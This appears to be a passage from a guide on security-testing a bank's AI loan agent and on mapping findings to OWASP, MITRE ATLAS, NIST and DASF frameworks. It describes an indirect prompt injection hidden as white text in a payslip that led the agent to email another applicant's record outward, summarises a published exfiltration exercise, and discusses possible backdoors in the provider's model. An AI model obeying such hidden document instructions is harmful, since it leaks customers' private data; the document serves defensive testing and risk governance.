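The report should list what the testers left out and who carries each risk:

| Left out | Reason | Who carries the risk |
|---|---|---|
| The model's training data and weights | The provider doesn't share them | The head of lending, who decides how much the agent may do |
| The provider's servers and staff | The contract forbids attacks on them | The vendor manager, who relies on the provider's outside audit |
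| Later versions of the model | They don't exist yet | The agent's product owner, who must order a retest before any switch |
| Unfair treatment of some groups of applicants | This needs loan data and statistics more than attacks | The chief compliance officer, who commissions a separate study |
| Other teams' applications on the platform | The budget doesn't cover them | The head of the platform team |

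The provider could have trained the model on poisoned data, and a backdoor might stay hidden through any number of API calls. The bank can't rule this out, but it can find out how much damage a compromised model could do. On the test copy, the testers replace the model with a short script that makes whatever tool calls an attacker would want. If the script can't get customer data out, the permissions around the model are working. Otherwise, the bank is relying on a model it can't inspect to protect that data.

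To help with some of the rest, the bank should ask for a contract that includes a fixed model version, notice before the provider retires it, and the results of the provider's own tests for prompt injection. Compensation from the provider might cover some of the losses after a leak, but using AI doesn't change a bank's underlying legal obligations, according to Morrison Foerster's summary of the OCC's guide. Examiners will put their questions to the bank, and referring them to the supplier will be a poor answer.

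### A hidden instruction in a payslip

The platform inspection finds that the agent reads customer data through an account that can open every customer's record. The developers chose this because the agent has to work for any applicant.

The testers adapt their attack on the agent from a published case. PromptRiskDB's *Threat intelligence atlas*, a third-party copy of ATLAS data, describes an exercise by researchers at the security company Zenity. The researchers found an email inbox that an AI agent managed and used prompt injections to learn which data sources and tools the agent had. They then wrote a prompt that made the agent retrieve private customer data and send it out through its own email tool. Microsoft fixed the problem, so those prompts no longer work, but others might.

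The bank's testers create two fictitious applicants, Carla and Dev, and give Dev an account number that appears nowhere else. They upload a payslip for Carla with white text on a white background. In the first version of the text, they ask the agent to describe its tools in its next email to Carla, and it does. In the second, they write that Carla's file is incomplete without Dev's record and instruct the agent to send both to an outside address. In the measured test, they run 20 versions of the text 10 times each, and Dev's account number reaches their inbox in 11 of the 200 runs.

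Telling the model to ignore instructions in documents might reduce the 11 but, as with the broadband company's invoices, wouldn't remove the weakness. Two other changes do more:

- The email tool takes the recipient's address from the loan file, so the model can no longer choose it.
- The agent can open only the record of the applicant whose case it is handling.

The records also need a correction where the bank's description of the agent says that a human is in the loop. Morrison Foerster explains that in the OCC's guide this generally means a person reviews and approves an action before it happens, while a human "on the loop" monitors the system and can step in. The description is right about loans, because a loan officer approves every recommendation, but wrong about the emails, which nobody approves and nobody was monitoring.

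In the retest, the agent tries to open Dev's record in 9 of 200 attempts, and the platform refuses every time. The report gives both numbers. The head of lending accepts the remaining risk in writing, with a review due when the bank next changes the model or gives the agent another tool. The decision goes into the bank's ordinary operational risk register because the OCC tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk.

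### The finding in a crosswalk

A crosswalk is a table that matches the entries of one framework to those of another. For the payslip attack it looks like this:

| Framework and edition | Closest entry | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications, 2026 | LLM01:2026, prompt injection | The weakness in the application |
| OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications, December 2025 | ASI01, agent goal hijack | The agent working for the attacker |
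| MITRE ATLAS, release 2026.07 | AML.T0051.001, LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect | How the instruction got in |
| MITRE ATLAS, release 2026.07 | AML.T0086, Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation | How the data got out |
| NIST AI 100-2 E2025 | NISTAML.015, indirect prompt injection, with a privacy goal | The class of attack and its aim |
| DASF 3.0 | Risk 9.1, prompt injection | The risk in requests to the model |
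| DASF 3.0 | Control DASF 5, access to data | The fix to the agent's permissions |
| NIST AI RMF 1.0 | Measure 2.7, security and resilience | The test that the bank should have on file |

The bank's own report needs only the OWASP, ATLAS and AI RMF rows, plus DASF 5 for the platform team. Whoever writes it should look up each entry in the newest edition on the day of writing, since ATLAS and the NIST taxonomy are both changing.

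MITRE rates AML.T0086 as Realized, because real attackers have sent data out through an agent's tools. The payslip reached the agent through a technique that isn't in the table, Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application (AML.T0093), which MITRE rates as only Demonstrated. A manager who thinks the attack is far-fetched should see the Realized rating.

### Where crosswalks mislead

Two entries in the same row are rarely equivalent. LLM01 covers both instructions that a user types and instructions hidden in a document. MITRE's AML.T0051.001 (*Indirect*) covers only text that reaches the model through a separate channel, such as a database or website. A vendor who typed 50 hostile messages into the agent's chat window could fairly report a test for LLM01, but a crosswalk would then wrongly show that the bank had also been tested for AML.T0051.001. Measure 2.7 is broader still, because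 it covers the security of the whole system. A leaking payslip is relevant evidence for Measure 2.7, but a reader can't infer anything about payslips from a tick beside that measure.

Frameworks may also draw the boundary between two attacks differently. The January 2024 edition of NIST's taxonomy classified jailbreaking as a kind of direct prompt injection, which Willison (2024), a software developer who writes about AI security, called a mistake. If a bank counted prompt injections under that scheme and a vendor used a narrower definition, their counts would not be directly comparable.

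One finding can match many entries. Besides the two in the table, the payslip attack fits at least five others in ATLAS: prompt infiltration, prompt obfuscation (the white text), tool invocation, data collection through an agent's tools, and data leakage. A report that counted techniques would count this one leak at least seven times. *Framework Mapping and Comparison*, an online guide that matches 30 OWASP entries to ATLAS and the AI RMF, sensibly advises choosing the one or two most relevant techniques.

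The guide's own tables show why someone has to check the numbers. It uses the 2025 list for language models, so some of its codes, such as LLM06, now point to a different risk. For tool misuse by agents, it omits the two techniques that fit best, AML.T0053 (AI Agent Tool Invocation) and AML.T0086. It lists AML.T0048 instead, under the name "Command Injection via LLM Output", but ATLAS uses that number for External Harms. It also matches leaks of sensitive information to Measure 2.6 as the privacy outcome, but in the AI RMF, Measure 2.6 covers safety and Measure 2.10 covers privacy.

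Some of these problems are due to age, and others are mistakes that a newer edition wouldn't fix. The guide warns that many of its matches are approximate and that a risk with no ATLAS entry is still a risk. But a consultant who copied its tables into the bank's report would send the privacy officer to the wrong outcome, and an examiner who noticed would question whether the rest of the report had been checked.

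A technique sometimes keeps its number while its name or meaning changes. MITRE renamed AML.T0053 in autumn 2025, for example, and the July 2026 definition also covers applications that an agent opens indirectly, such as through a link, without using one of its own tools. An old report that marks the technique as tested may not have covered that route.

Official crosswalks need the same care. Databricks warns that its compendium may contain inaccuracies or omissions. One public copy describes only 12 of the 13 components in DASF version 3.0, omitting the agent component. A bank that filled in that copy for its loan agent could complete every row without seeing the risks specific to agents.

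A match can also point to a control that wouldn't have helped. Data leaving the bank would naturally be matched to DASF 62, which covers outgoing traffic, but that control wouldn't stop the agent's messages because they leave through the bank's own mail server, which any sensible network rule would allow. The testers would discover this in minutes by trying it, but they couldn't learn it from matching entries.

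### Ticked categories and other mistakes

The most common mistake is to count ticked categories as coverage. Suppose untrusted text can reach the loan agent by four routes: uploaded documents, applicants' emails, notes from loan brokers and comments in credit reports. An attacker might want the agent to send out data, change a recommendation or alter a customer's record. That makes 12 combinations of route and outcome. A vendor who tests uploaded documents for the first two outcomes has covered 2 of the 12, but can still tick LLM01 and go on to report "10 out of 10 OWASP risks tested".

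The bank should ask for the grid instead. It takes an hour to draw, and an empty cell shows what nobody tried. Each cell should also give the number of attempts and the testers' skill, because one weak attempt is enough to fill a cell, so a full grid doesn't prove that the agent is safe.

The testing budget should also be divided according to how much damage a failure could do, not how long each framework document is. DASF 3.0 lists 97 risks and OWASP's list for language models has ten, but that doesn't justify spending ten times as long on the platform. Morrison Foerster lists factors that a bank might use to classify a system, including whether a decision is reversible, how sensitive the data is and how much the system does alone. The loan agent's emails, which could leak a bank statement that nobody can recall, score badly on all three.

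Crosswalks can also split responsibility between teams. The payslip finding appears under the application, the platform and governance, so three teams may each fix their part and assume somebody else has checked the whole. *Framework Mapping and Comparison* recommends a single owner for any risk that spans several lists. At the bank this should be the agent's product owner, who can't close the finding until the complete attack fails in the retest.

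Banks don't need to rearrange all their records under the 16 headings of the OCC's guide. Newsroom America reports that examiners should adapt their work to the importance of each use and the size of the bank, so a community bank with one drafting assistant doesn't need a separate folder for each heading. The loan agent needs thorough records, but an examiner can follow the payslip finding from the first email to the signed decision whatever headings the bank uses.
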